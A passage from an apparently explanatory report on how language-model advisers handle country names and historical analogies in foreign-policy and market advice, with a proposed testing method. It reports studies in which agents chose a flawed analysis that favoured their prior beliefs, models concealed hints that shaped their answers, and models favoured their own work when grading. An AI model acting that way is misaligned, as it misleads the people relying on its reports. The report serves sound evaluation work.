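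When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B each recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half of the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. When a middle option such as threatening force was added, many recommendations shifted to it, but the American and British governments still got the most escalatory advice. Models were also generally less likely to recommend that China and Russia intervene abroad.

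Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) added DeepSeek V3 in the published version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, and the model was among the more escalatory ones. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, the United Kingdom and France than to China and Russia.

The study is large enough that the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but the cause is unclear. The opponent often changes along with the country that receives the advice. In the published version of the border scenario, the United States always faces Mexico and Russia always faces China. Any sensible adviser would worry more about a war between Russia and China. Jensen and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the scenarios that all five main countries shared, but the opponent can still differ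 between countries within a shared scenario.

The names also carry information that the scenarios leave out, such as alliances and nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues suggest that models may be responding to the type of government, or to what their training data contains about each country. CSIS's results can't separate these explanations from surface matching. (Memory of outcomes is a smaller concern, because most of the scenarios are hypothetical.)

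Some of the name changes also change which historical precedent is most obvious. In another scenario, a weaker country's reforms threaten a stronger country's companies, and the stronger government is considering intervention. When the countries are Guatemala and the United States, the scenario closely resembles 1954, when the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's government after a land reform that hurt an American fruit company. Another pair, Argentina and the United Kingdom, brings no such famous case to mind. Comparing the advice for the two pairs would directly test whether a familiar precedent influences a model, but the published results don't break the advice down by pair.

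### The same policy with a different sponsor

The models in the CSIS benchmark are now old, but newer ones also respond to country names. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to rate two dull proposals from 0 to 100. The proposals were a shared digital platform for customs paperwork and a shared platform for reporting cyberattacks. Only the government supporting the proposal varied. The table gives the average rating over both proposals when the models answered with only a number.

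| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |

This comparison is cleaner than the CSIS one because nothing else in the proposal changed, but it is much smaller, with ten runs for each combination of proposal and sponsor.

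A lower score for a Russian proposal may be reasonable. Countries that report cyberattacks to one another reveal their weaknesses, so it matters whether one of the sponsors might exploit them. Claude's scores fit this explanation fairly well. It rated the customs platform only 1 point lower with Russian support than with American support, but it rated the cyberattack platform about 29 points lower. Gemini rated even the customs platform 48.5 points lower with Russian support. Customs data can be sensitive too, but a penalty that large for a routine proposal looks more like a general reaction to the country's name.

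A better test would state who runs the platform and who can read the data. If the score stayed low even when the proposal gave the sponsor no access, the name's effect on the score would be harder to justify.

Asking for a short justification also changed the scores. DeepSeek's average for Russian support fell from 81.0 to 47.8, while Gemini's rose from 36.2 to 52.2. DeepSeek wrote that American support added credibility but that Russian support might signal ulterior motives. Governments will usually want reasons, so an auditor who asks a model only for scores may miss a bias that appears in ordinary use, or find one that mostly goes away.

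### Identical evidence about Taiwan and Cyprus

Yang (2026) came closest to changing the names attached to a set of historical cases. The experiments in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* used GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as agents that could inspect files and write and run code. In one task, each agent received 843 invented records about attacks on islands: 31 historical analogies, 76 expert assessments and 736 military simulation results. It then had to estimate the probability that an attacker would achieve decisive success in 2028.

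The numbers were the same in every version, but the attacker and target were China and Taiwan, Turkey and Cyprus, or "State A" and "State B". The true probability built into the data was 0.58. An agent reading the records could use its own judgement about how much weight to give each kind of evidence and whether to use only recent historical cases.

To measure the agents' prior beliefs, Yang had first asked each one, without giving it any data, to compare the three possible attacks in pairs and choose the one more likely to succeed. This gave 162 comparisons, from three pairs, two orders, nine ways of asking and three phrasings of each claim. All four agents rated Turkey more likely to succeed than China. When they analysed the records, they generally followed these beliefs and gave Turkey the higher probability. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception, because its yes-or-no answer on whether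 the attacker would probably succeed did not depend on the names.

This can be perfectly good reasoning. Suppose an analyst starts with a 60% chance of success for Turkey and 35% for China, and that the records favour success by a factor of 1.4. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by that factor:

- Turkey: 0.60/0.40 × 1.4 = 2.1, which is a probability of 68%.
- China: 0.35/0.65 × 1.4 = 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

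The same evidence then leads to "yes" for one country and "no" for the other, without inconsistency. There are also good reasons to start from different numbers. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 and still has troops in the north of the island, whereas China would have to cross a defended strait. The name Cyprus itself brings to mind the 1974 invasion, a close analogy with the same attacker and target.

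But a user who gives an agent a set of records may want to know what those records show. Yang points out that the user may not realise the answer also depends on the agent's own beliefs, or may guess those beliefs wrongly.

#### Changing the rules of evidence

An agent that changes its method to suit the name is harder to defend. Yang tested for this by giving agents 20,000 invented patient records and asking whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The records described the exposure as either alcohol or a COVID-19 vaccine. In the first dataset, the exposure was harmful. The right analysis adjusts only for differences between patients before exposure. Also adjusting for doctor visits and medicines after exposure is a mistake that hides some of the harm in these data.

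In the second dataset, there was no harm, but the same mistake made it look as if there was. An agent with a fixed view of the right method should use it in both datasets. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent chose the mistaken analysis for its final answer.

| Agent | Real harm, alcohol | Real harm, vaccine | No harm, alcohol | No harm, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
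| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM and Gemini made the mistake more often when it favoured what they already believed, by hiding harm from the vaccine or inventing harm from alcohol. Claude did this only when the mistake hid harm from the vaccine. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the mistaken analysis, which is good evidence that an agent can have strong beliefs and still apply one standard.

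Clearer instructions helped but did not solve the problem. GLM originally found harm in 12% of the vaccine runs on the harmful data, compared with 100% of the alcohol runs. The vaccine figure rose to 28% when the prompt specified that the question was about the total effect, and to 46% when the files also made clear which measurements came after the exposure.

The design distinguishes using real information from misusing it better than the other name-changing experiments do. Knowing that vaccines are generally safe is a reason to doubt a surprising result, but not to change which measurements count. The equivalent mistake with historical cases would be to use only recent wars when asking about Taiwan, because they suggest it would hold out, but every war when asking about Cyprus. Yang let the agents choose their method in this way but examined those choices in detail only for the medical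 task. The signs of biased analysis were weaker in the geopolitical task.

### Crisis simulations

Simulations put models through a longer crisis and often compare them with people. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran an early one for *Human vs. Machine* (2024), recruiting 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, to advise the American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each played the same game by simulating whole teams. Teams could choose from 21 actions over two rounds. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of them about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4, the number was 8.

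The researchers deliberately kept the real country names, so we can't tell from the game what difference the names made. They did vary some facts that ought to matter. The experts and both models responded differently depending on whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo, as one would hope of an adviser who attends to causes. But the models' simulated teams behaved much the same whether the prompt described their members as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

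Newer models agree with people only some of the time. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the materials from four exercises that American universities had run with students. The exercises covered the Middle East, the Arctic, a US wildfire, and tensions between the US, China and Taiwan. Each country or organisation chose economic, security and political actions from fixed menus.

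| Model | Same choice as students, round 1 | Same choice as students, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each menu had three to six options, so a random choice would match the students' 17% to 33% of the time. Agreement in the second round was close to chance. Solopova and colleagues think that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops. A simpler explanation is that the students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the models seem to have planned their second move without knowing what had happened after the first. The published prompt calls for both rounds in a single answer.

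Matching the students also doesn't mean that a model gave good advice. Solopova and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' explanations for their choices into 11 categories. For every model, stability and de-escalation was the main argument about a third of the time. No category covered historical precedent, so an explanation that cited Munich would have gone under deterrence or reputation.

#### Fictional countries and a real war

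Another approach is to remove the real names. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers against one another in 21 games, some with a deadline and some open-ended. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with deadlines. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three quarters of those with deadlines.

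A deadline is a structural feature of a crisis, because a leader who is losing must act before it passes. The models' results depended heavily on whether there was a deadline, although each percentage comes from only a handful of games. The fictional names may also disguise the two countries less than they seem to, because Payne based them loosely on the Cold War rivals and a model could easily recognise them. The same models never chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure, which is worrying in an adviser whatever the cause.

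*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) kept the real names but ruled out memory of the outcome by testing models on the war in the Middle East that began in late February 2026, after their training had ended. The study chose 11 moments from the first days of the war and gave the models only the news available by then, along with 42 questions whose answers would later become known. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and supplies than about political signals among many governments. At first they expected the fighting to be contained quickly, but they moved towards predicting a longer war as more news arrived.

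Since the models could not have read how this war went, their forecasts are better evidence of reasoning than forecasts of older wars would be. They could still have drawn on earlier wars involving the same countries, and some of those comparisons may have been poor. Repeating the questions with invented country names but the same military and economic facts would help show how much the names affected the forecasts.

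None of these simulation studies counted which historical precedents the models cited. Someone could do this with fairly little effort using Payne's public results, which include about 780,000 words of the models' reasoning.

### How memory can pass for judgement

An investor who wants to know whether a model gives good advice will naturally test it on past crises. Suppose the investor asks what to do in late March 2020, when the pandemic has caused share prices to collapse. The model recommends buying, citing the crash of 1987, after which American shares recovered within two years, rather than the crash of 1929, after which they took about 25. Prices did recover quickly in 2020, as the 1987 precedent suggested, but the model had read about that recovery in training. It may therefore have settled on the advice first and then found a precedent to support it.

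In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) showed that language models could recall exact values of economic and financial data from before the end of their training. Telling the models to use only information from before a given date did not prevent this. Hiding names and dates was not reliable either, because models could often work them out from the remaining details. Li and colleagues cite a similar finding that models can't reliably pretend not to know an outcome.

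If a model saw the outcome in training, a correct forecast could come from either skill or memory. Finding no sign of memory doesn't rule it out, because the test may have missed it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found no recall of data from after the models' training, so forecasts of later events are a much better test of skill.

#### Hiding a company's name

A company's name can also make a forecast worse. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated by GPT Sentiment Analysis*, had a GPT model judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company, and then simulated trading on its judgements. They repeated this after removing the company's name and other identifying details. They expected two effects:

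- Look-ahead bias would help the model when it saw the name, because it might remember what the share price did next.
- Distraction would hurt it, because its general impression of the company might colour its reading of the headline.

For the period covered by the model's training, trading on the anonymous headlines was more profitable than trading on the original ones, so distraction reduced profits more than memory increased them. The difference was greater for large companies, about which the model presumably knew more.

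Distraction of this kind resembles surface matching. A model that is biased in favor of a famous company may treat its profit warning as a temporary setback, but treat the same warning from an unknown company as serious. General knowledge of a company can also be useful, for example knowing that it has large cash reserves, which make a bad quarter easier to survive. The study used an early model, so the balance of the two effects could well be different now.

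Comparing named and anonymous headlines from before and after the end of training would help separate the causes. If the name helps only with earlier headlines, memory is the likely reason. If it hurts in both periods, the name is probably distracting the model.

#### A firm that seems to learn from history

Ghosh (2026) found signs of a similar problem with much newer models in *Frontier Autolab*, which simulates a technology company from 1990 to 2040. In each of nine periods, a model playing the company's staff reads a briefing with the facts known at the time and decides what the company should build. A judge compares the decision with what really happened and writes lessons that the company has to use in later periods. This should make the company better at reasoning from its own history.

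In all four runs, the company's scores rose over the six historical periods, by an average of 1.4 to 2.6 points out of 100 per period. The judge also rated each decision for hindsight from 0 to 10, where 10 meant none. This rating had a correlation of −0.58 with the total score, so higher scores tended to come with more signs of hindsight. The company may have improved because it learned, or because the models knew more about recent technology and could more easily name the winners.

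The choice of facts can reveal the outcome even when every fact has the right date. One briefing for January 1990 featured a 1989 proposal for linked documents at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva. That proposal became the World Wide Web. An executive in 1990 could have read it but would have had little reason to pick it out of thousands. An investor who tests a model with facts from just before an old crash may accidentally reveal the outcome in the same way, by including the one warning that turned out to matter.

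Ghosh presents these results as exploratory. The same model served as judge and players in every run, and material from the first run had probably leaked into the later ones. Ghosh suggests adding an invented history of technology and periods after the models' training, neither of which a model could remember.

### Recent returns and retrieved market episodes

The simplest historical comparison in finance is to judge next month by last month. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that a language model's forecasts, like those of human investors, relied too heavily on a stock's recent performance, even though individual stocks' returns tend to reverse over short periods. The forecasts were also too optimistic on average, but the model was better than people at judging forecast uncertainty.

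Newer models can make the same kind of mistake, as Claude Opus did in FutureSearch's example of the Argentine peso.

Searching the whole record for similar periods might work better. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*. They started with a standard machine-learning program that predicts American stock returns from 30 characteristics, such as a stock's volatility and trading volume. For each month, they measured how the program's reliance on each characteristic had changed over the previous six months. They then retrieved the five earlier periods with the most similar changes and had a language model mention them in a written explanation.

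Kim and colleagues tested whether the retrieved periods were informative by using what the market did after each period to predict its return in the following month. They compared this method with others, including choosing periods at random.

| Method | Average error in the monthly return |
|---|---|
| Periods with similar changes in the program | 3.996 points |
| Periods with similar market conditions | 3.997 points |
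| Random periods | 4.040 points |
| Recent returns | 4.128 points |

The retrieved periods gave an error 0.044 percentage points smaller than random ones, when the typical error was 4 points. This slightly overstates the advantage, because the researchers chose the number and length of the periods to make the method's error as small as possible. Across the nine settings they tried, the retrieved periods did worse than random periods in four and worse than recent returns in six.

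Monthly market returns are extremely hard to predict, so the result doesn't show that historical comparison is useless to investors. A past episode might help someone understand a risk without improving next month's forecast. A separate retrieval program, not the language model, chose the periods.

Readers still rated explanations higher when they included the past periods. Ten people with an interest in investing, but no expertise, each read two pairs of explanations, with and without the periods. On a five-point scale, the average rating for usefulness in making decisions was 3.80 with the periods and 3.35 without them, and the average for willingness to use the explanations was 3.35 with them and 2.80 without. These differences are uncertain because there were only 20 ratings of each version. No one read a version with random periods, so we can't tell whether readers valued the right precedents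 or just the presence of some history. The result gives little reason to expect that readers would notice if the precedents carried almost no information.

### From a poor comparison to a decision

Very few of these studies examine analogies directly. Most changed a name and recorded the advice, or compared a model's choices with people's, without asking which past case the model had in mind. Kim and colleagues did study historical analogies, but not a language model's choice of them. For a poor comparison to affect a real decision, several things would have to happen in turn:

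1. An official or investor describes the situation using its real names. This is how people normally ask for advice.
2. The model retrieves a past case because of those names. Li, Yuan and colleagues noticed older models doing this in their search for historical parallels.
3. The model fails to reject the case, although its causes are different. GPT-4 usually failed to do so in the business experiment, but the best reasoning models did much better.
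4. The model bases its recommendation on the case. The CSIS benchmark and Chupilkin's experiment show that names can change a recommendation, but not that a precedent was responsible.
5. The reader finds the comparison persuasive. The ratings of the market explanations point this way, as do the survey experiments in which a historical analogy made a president's decision look better.
6. Nobody checks the comparison before acting on it. This is most likely in a crisis, when there is little time, or when the reader doesn't know the history well enough to object.

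No study has followed a model's advice through all six steps. The biggest gap is between the second and fourth steps. A model could recommend force more often to the United States than to Russia without drawing on any past war, perhaps because its training data contains more articles urging American presidents to act. In that case, giving the model a better precedent might not change its advice.

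## How to test the analogies in a model's advice

The crisis studies changed the names in a briefing, and the medical studies changed the symptoms that decided a diagnosis. Anyone who plans to rely on an adviser model can combine the two designs to find out which kind of change affects its advice. The test requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

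### Writing the cases

Suppose a defence ministry wants to know how adviser models handle decisions about intervening abroad. It could proceed like this:

1. Experts write a one-page briefing about an invented country. A general has seized a foreign-owned port, and the neighbouring governments must decide whether to send troops.
2. Before any model reads the briefing, the experts agree on the fact that ought to decide the matter. Here it is a report that the general has signed orders to take the next port along the coast if nobody responds.
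3. They write a surface version. The general gets a new name and loses his uniform, and the country moves to another continent, but the orders stay the same.
4. They write a causal version. The general keeps his name and uniform, but his orders now tell the troops to go home once the port's revenue has paid off a debt.
5. The ministry gives each version to the model many times, in separate conversations, and counts how often it recommends intervention.

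In the surface version, moving the country to another continent may also change who its allies are, so every version has to state the alliances. The two edits should also be about the same length and appear in about the same place in the briefing. Otherwise the model may respond more to the longer or more prominent edit.

Write P for the probability that the model recommends intervention, estimated from the share of runs in which it does. The test then has two measures:

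- Surface sensitivity = |P(original) − P(surface version)|
- Structural sensitivity = |P(original) − P(causal version)|

The figures below are invented to show how the measures work.

| | Original | Surface version | Causal version | Surface sensitivity | Structural sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Adviser B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

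The two advisers give the same advice on the original case, so an ordinary test would rate them equally. But A's support for intervention drops sharply when the case omits the general's uniform and hardly changes when it omits his plan to expand, while B's drops sharply only when it omits the plan.

Small sensitivities mean little, because they are absolute differences and chance alone will push them above zero. A model with a true probability of 0.80 on both versions would show an average difference of about 0.045 with 100 runs of each, and about 0.10 with 20 runs of each. So even with 100 runs, A's structural sensitivity of 0.05 is no evidence that the orders affected its advice. Its surface sensitivity of 0.30 is far too large to be due to chance. Extra runs reduce this noise but don't show how the model behaves on other cases, so the ministry also needs many different briefings.

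The absolute value also doesn't show the direction of a change. An adviser that went from 0.30 to 0.80 when the threat of further seizures disappeared would have a structural sensitivity of 0.50, the same as B's, even though its advice had moved in the wrong direction. The experts should therefore write down in advance which way the advice ought to move.

### When is the second adviser better?

B is preferable only if the experts agree that the changed cause matters. Suppose the general is also holding 300 foreign sailors hostage in the port, and the experts think this justifies intervention whatever he plans to do next. His orders are then nearly irrelevant, so A's change of 0.05 is about right, and B is wrong to stop supporting intervention because of them. A's response to uniforms would still be a problem. If the experts are evenly divided, the test can show how the two advisers differ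 but not which is better.

Experts may agree less than one would hope. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had two people independently label whether later astronomy papers had answered a set of research questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.17. Kappa adjusts for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

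If two labels are equally common, two people will agree 50% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.17 would mean that they agreed about 58% of the time. Mao used more than two labels, and judging whether a paper answers a question differs from judging whether a general's orders justify a war. Still, the people in Mao's study were careful and had written evidence in front of them.

Having several models vote may not solve the problem. In Mao's study, the leading models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.60 but with the professional annotator at only 0.17 to 0.26, probably because the models shared some habits of judgement that the annotator did not. Mao recommends measuring how well people agree with one another before grading any person or model against their labels.

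For the port case, the ministry could give the briefings to a separate group of experts without telling them which fact had changed. Each expert would read one version and say whether to intervene. If the share in favour falls from 80% to 30% between the original and causal versions, the cause affects the experts' judgment, as the test requires, and the ministry can compare their shift with the models'. If the share hardly changes, the ministry should drop the case or rewrite it.

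### Cases where no precedent fits

A good adviser sometimes has to say that none of the available precedents is useful. Models have often failed to do this. GPT-4 treated almost every story it had read as a relevant analogy once a hint suggested using one, and newer models often pick an answer in a medical exam even when every option is wrong.

To test whether a model rejects precedents that don't fit, the ministry could supply three with each briefing. In half of the briefings one precedent would fit, and in the other half all three would be distractors. The ministry should report how often the model rejects all three when none fits, and how often it wrongly rejects all three when one does. The second rate is needed because a model that rejected every precedent would score perfectly on the first.

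The wording of the question can strongly affect how often a model rejects the options it is given. In the medical tests, DeepSeek-R1 did so far more often when "none" was a listed option than when it had to leave the answer blank. Ministers don't usually offer "none" as an option, so at least some prompts should ask which historical case the crisis resembles without offering it. The experts also need to confirm that no case fits, as a clinician did for some of the altered medical questions.

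Requiring an adviser to reject an analogy completely is often too strict. The neighbouring governments might be able to use Mexico's seizure of its oil industry to estimate what compensation to expect for the port, but not to predict whether the general's army will stop there. An adviser that used the precedent for the first purpose and explicitly not for the second would deserve full marks. The grading rules should allow for this, although it makes grading harder.

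A model that rejects all three precedents may still be influenced by them. To check, the ministry can give it the same briefing without the precedents. If the model recommends intervention 50% of the time without them and 70% of the time with them, the precedents affected its advice, even though it rejected them in every memo.

### Whether the cited precedent made a difference

A model can also cite a precedent that had no effect on its advice. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the answer. A minister who reads that the port is another Munich will want to know whether the comparison led to the recommendation or the model added it afterwards as justification.

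The simplest check is to take the precedent away. If the briefing supplied it, the ministry deletes it and asks again. If the model thought of it unprompted, the ministry tells it not to use that case. Suppose the probability of recommending intervention stays at 0.80. There are at least three explanations:

- The precedent was decoration.
- The precedent mattered, but other facts in the briefing were enough to support the same advice without it.
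- The model still relied on the precedent and merely stopped mentioning it.

Deleting any paragraph might affect the advice, so the ministry should also delete an unimportant paragraph of the same length and compare the two changes in the advice.

Changing a precedent's outcome is more informative than deleting the precedent. This works best with an invented precedent, because a model's training data already includes how Munich turned out. In both versions, a neighbouring state tolerates the seizure of a port, but the aggressor takes two more ports in one version and nothing further happens in the other. If a model gives the same advice either way while citing the precedent as its main reason, the precedent is probably not the actual reason for the advice.

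Research on faithfulness has mostly used hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* found that the final answer can reveal even less than the reasoning. A ministry that sees only the finished memo may therefore miss an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning, and should save the reasoning wherever the company makes it available.

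These studies found that models left out things that influenced their answers. A decorative precedent is the opposite failure, in which a model cites a precedent that didn't influence its advice. The two failures may not be equally common. If a model has learned that relying on a leaked answer looks bad and citing history looks good, it would hide the influence of the leaked answer and exaggerate the influence of history. The hint studies give a reason to distrust models' explanations in general, but they don't show how often adviser models add a precedent after the advice is already decided.

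### Testing advice against events

None of these tests shows whether the advice would have worked, because an invented port has no real outcomes. Forecasting questions do, but nobody can change one cause of a real event and observe the new result. A thorough evaluation would use both kinds of test.

Forecasting tests are quickest to run on past events, but a model may remember the outcome or find it while searching. Earlier financial studies tried to prevent this by hiding names. Two benchmarks from 2026 control the dates instead.

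#### WorldReasoner

*WorldReasoner* (June 2026) has 345 questions about events with known outcomes. For each question, the agent is given a pretend date, usually halfway between when the question opened and when it resolved, and can search only articles published before that date. A model may still know the outcome from training, so the researchers also drop a question for any model whose training ended after the question opened. Without searching, GPT-5.4 got 69.2% of the questions right before this filter and 52.7% after it. The filter also changes the mix of questions, which could explain part of the drop, but much of GPT-5.4's apparent skill probably came from remembering outcomes.

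The benchmark scores the agent's evidence and reasoning separately from its answer. Once an event is over, another agent reads the later coverage and draws up a graph of what caused what. The forecast then gets three marks:

- Accuracy is the share of answers that were right.
- Source precision is the share of the agent's cited sources that also appear in the evidence collected afterwards.
- Key-event recall is the share of the five most influential events in the later graph that the agent had put in its own causal graph, with roughly the same description and within seven days of the right date.

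The table gives averages over six models, the newest of which were GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4.

| What the agent had | Accuracy | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 58.7% | | |
| Memory, and had to draw a causal graph | 56.6% | | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 62.9% | |
| Search, and had to draw a causal graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| The same, one day before the outcome | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |

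Search helped the agents a lot, but those that had to set out the causes were, if anything, slightly less accurate. This is disappointing if you hope that a model will advise better when it has to explain the causal links. The causal graphs may have been poor, or the models may have drawn reasonable graphs but not used them to choose a probability. The researchers favour the second explanation, partly because, just before the outcome, GPT-4o found about as many key events as better forecasters but still forecast less accurately.

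Better evidence was associated with correct forecasts. Among agents that searched and drew a graph, source precision was 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for incorrect ones. The difference in key-event recall was much smaller (10.8% and 8.0%).

The recall figures look very poor but are hard to interpret. Some of the key events may have happened after the pretend date, in which case the agent would have had to predict them to within a week. The reference graphs are also unreliable. When people checked 492 of the events in them, they accepted 68%, found factual errors in 23%, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the claim, and could not verify the rest. They also didn't check every causal link, and those links matter most for judging an analogy.

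#### FABench

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, which came out in October. It has 287 questions, posed as of 1 July 2026, on subjects from central banks to box-office takings. Agents can search the live web and an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before that date.

Live search could easily reveal an outcome, since an old page may show newer headlines in its sidebar. A reviewing model therefore reads each page before the agent does. It isn't given the question, so it can't withhold a page just for pointing to the right answer. In the runs that used only the web, the reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When Wang and colleagues had it recheck 3,087 pages more carefully, it found 14 that it had wrongly let through.

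Agents answer with a probability, and the score is based on the squared error. A forecast of 0.8 has an error of 0.04 if the event happens (0.2²) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8²). The Brier Index turns the average error into a more readable number:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average squared error)

Perfect forecasts score 100, and answering 0.5 every time scores 50. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 58.4 when it could search and 54.3 when it couldn't. Search improved the scores of all eight models. A score of 58.4 removes only about 31% of the squared error that comes from always answering 0.5. But people also struggle to predict the future, and on the 54 questions that were also on Polymarket, a prediction market, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it.

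FABench doesn't score reasoning, but it saves every search and page the agent read, so researchers can trace how a forecast went wrong. One error is very close to a bad analogy. The question was whether the US Mint would release a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. The agents found a production timetable of several months for a gold coin, applied it to every Trump coin, and put the probability at 0.35 or lower. The Mint then released a $1 coin on a fast track. It had not announced the fast track, so a careful person might have been wrong too, but would have noticed that the timetable was for a different coin.

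Search corrected a different mistake about the Bank of Korea, in which the models used recent meetings as precedents even though the causes of the bank's decisions had changed. The bank had left interest rates alone at a long run of meetings, and without search the models gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.83 that it would do so again in July. Search results showed that the committee had split at its last vote and that inflation was speeding up. Every model then cut its probability to 0.30 or less, and the bank raised rates.

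A single outcome can also punish sound reasoning. Every model thought that Disney's live-action *Moana* would probably take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million, which was below every published forecast. An adviser who followed the evidence would have been wrong, while one who disliked musicals would have been right. That is why these benchmarks need hundreds of questions, and why the handful of traced cases can't show how often agents apply evidence to the wrong case. (Wang and colleagues traced eight.)

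### How far to trust the graders

Deciding whether a precedent fits, or whether a memo's causal argument is sound, takes a lot of judgement, unlike counting how often a model recommends intervention. A ministry with thousands of memos will be tempted to have another model make these assessments.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how well models judge proposals that have no answer key. Models predicted which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, but with only 92 pairs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 70%. The other leading models scored lower, down to about 41%, which is no better than chance.

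To produce the human labels, the researchers first judged the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only judgements made with strong confidence. A ministry could sensibly copy this procedure when its experts decide which causes matter. However, keeping only confident judgements removes the pairs of proposals that experts find difficult, and a minister most needs advice on difficult cases.

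A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither people nor Fable a fair chance. The reader roughly estimated that people spent ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The objection seems right, and it also applies to any ministry that plans to have busy officials grade memos between meetings.

Models do better on other tests of research judgement. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention an analysis that rates AI's taste in experiments above that of human experts. Models may well be better at spotting a flaw in a given comparison than at deciding which comparison is worth making.

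The research group Epoch AI tested the judgement of six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a chart or planning an experiment. Each model had one attempt at each task, with roughly the information a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on well-defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

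In one of the mistakes, GPT-6 Astra misjudged a cause. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Somebody who read only the report couldn't have known that the limit was the cause. A model that grades causal arguments could make the same kind of error about a war.

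*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard on any task in a second round in November. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. The first two habits are a problem if a ministry asks a model to write the test cases, because it would probably produce variations on Munich and Suez, the cases covered most in other models' training data. May made much the same complaint about statesmen, who took the first comparison that came to mind.

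In Epoch's tests, models also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, which found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more. An adviser model should therefore not grade its own memos. A model from another company is a better grader, provided that it isn't told which version of the briefing a memo answers and that experts also grade a random sample of the memos by hand.

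## Prompting and training for better comparison

A ministry that finds its adviser model responding to surface details such as uniforms will want to change how the model reasons, or at least how officials question it. Psychologists and historians have tried for decades to correct the same mistake in people, so their remedies are a sensible place to start.

### Comparing two cases before using either

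In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999) gave business school students two cases that used the same negotiating strategy. Some had to draw an analogy between the cases, and others received the cases separately. The students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in their own negotiations. In another experiment, undergraduates who received analogy training proposed the best strategies more often and compromised less often.

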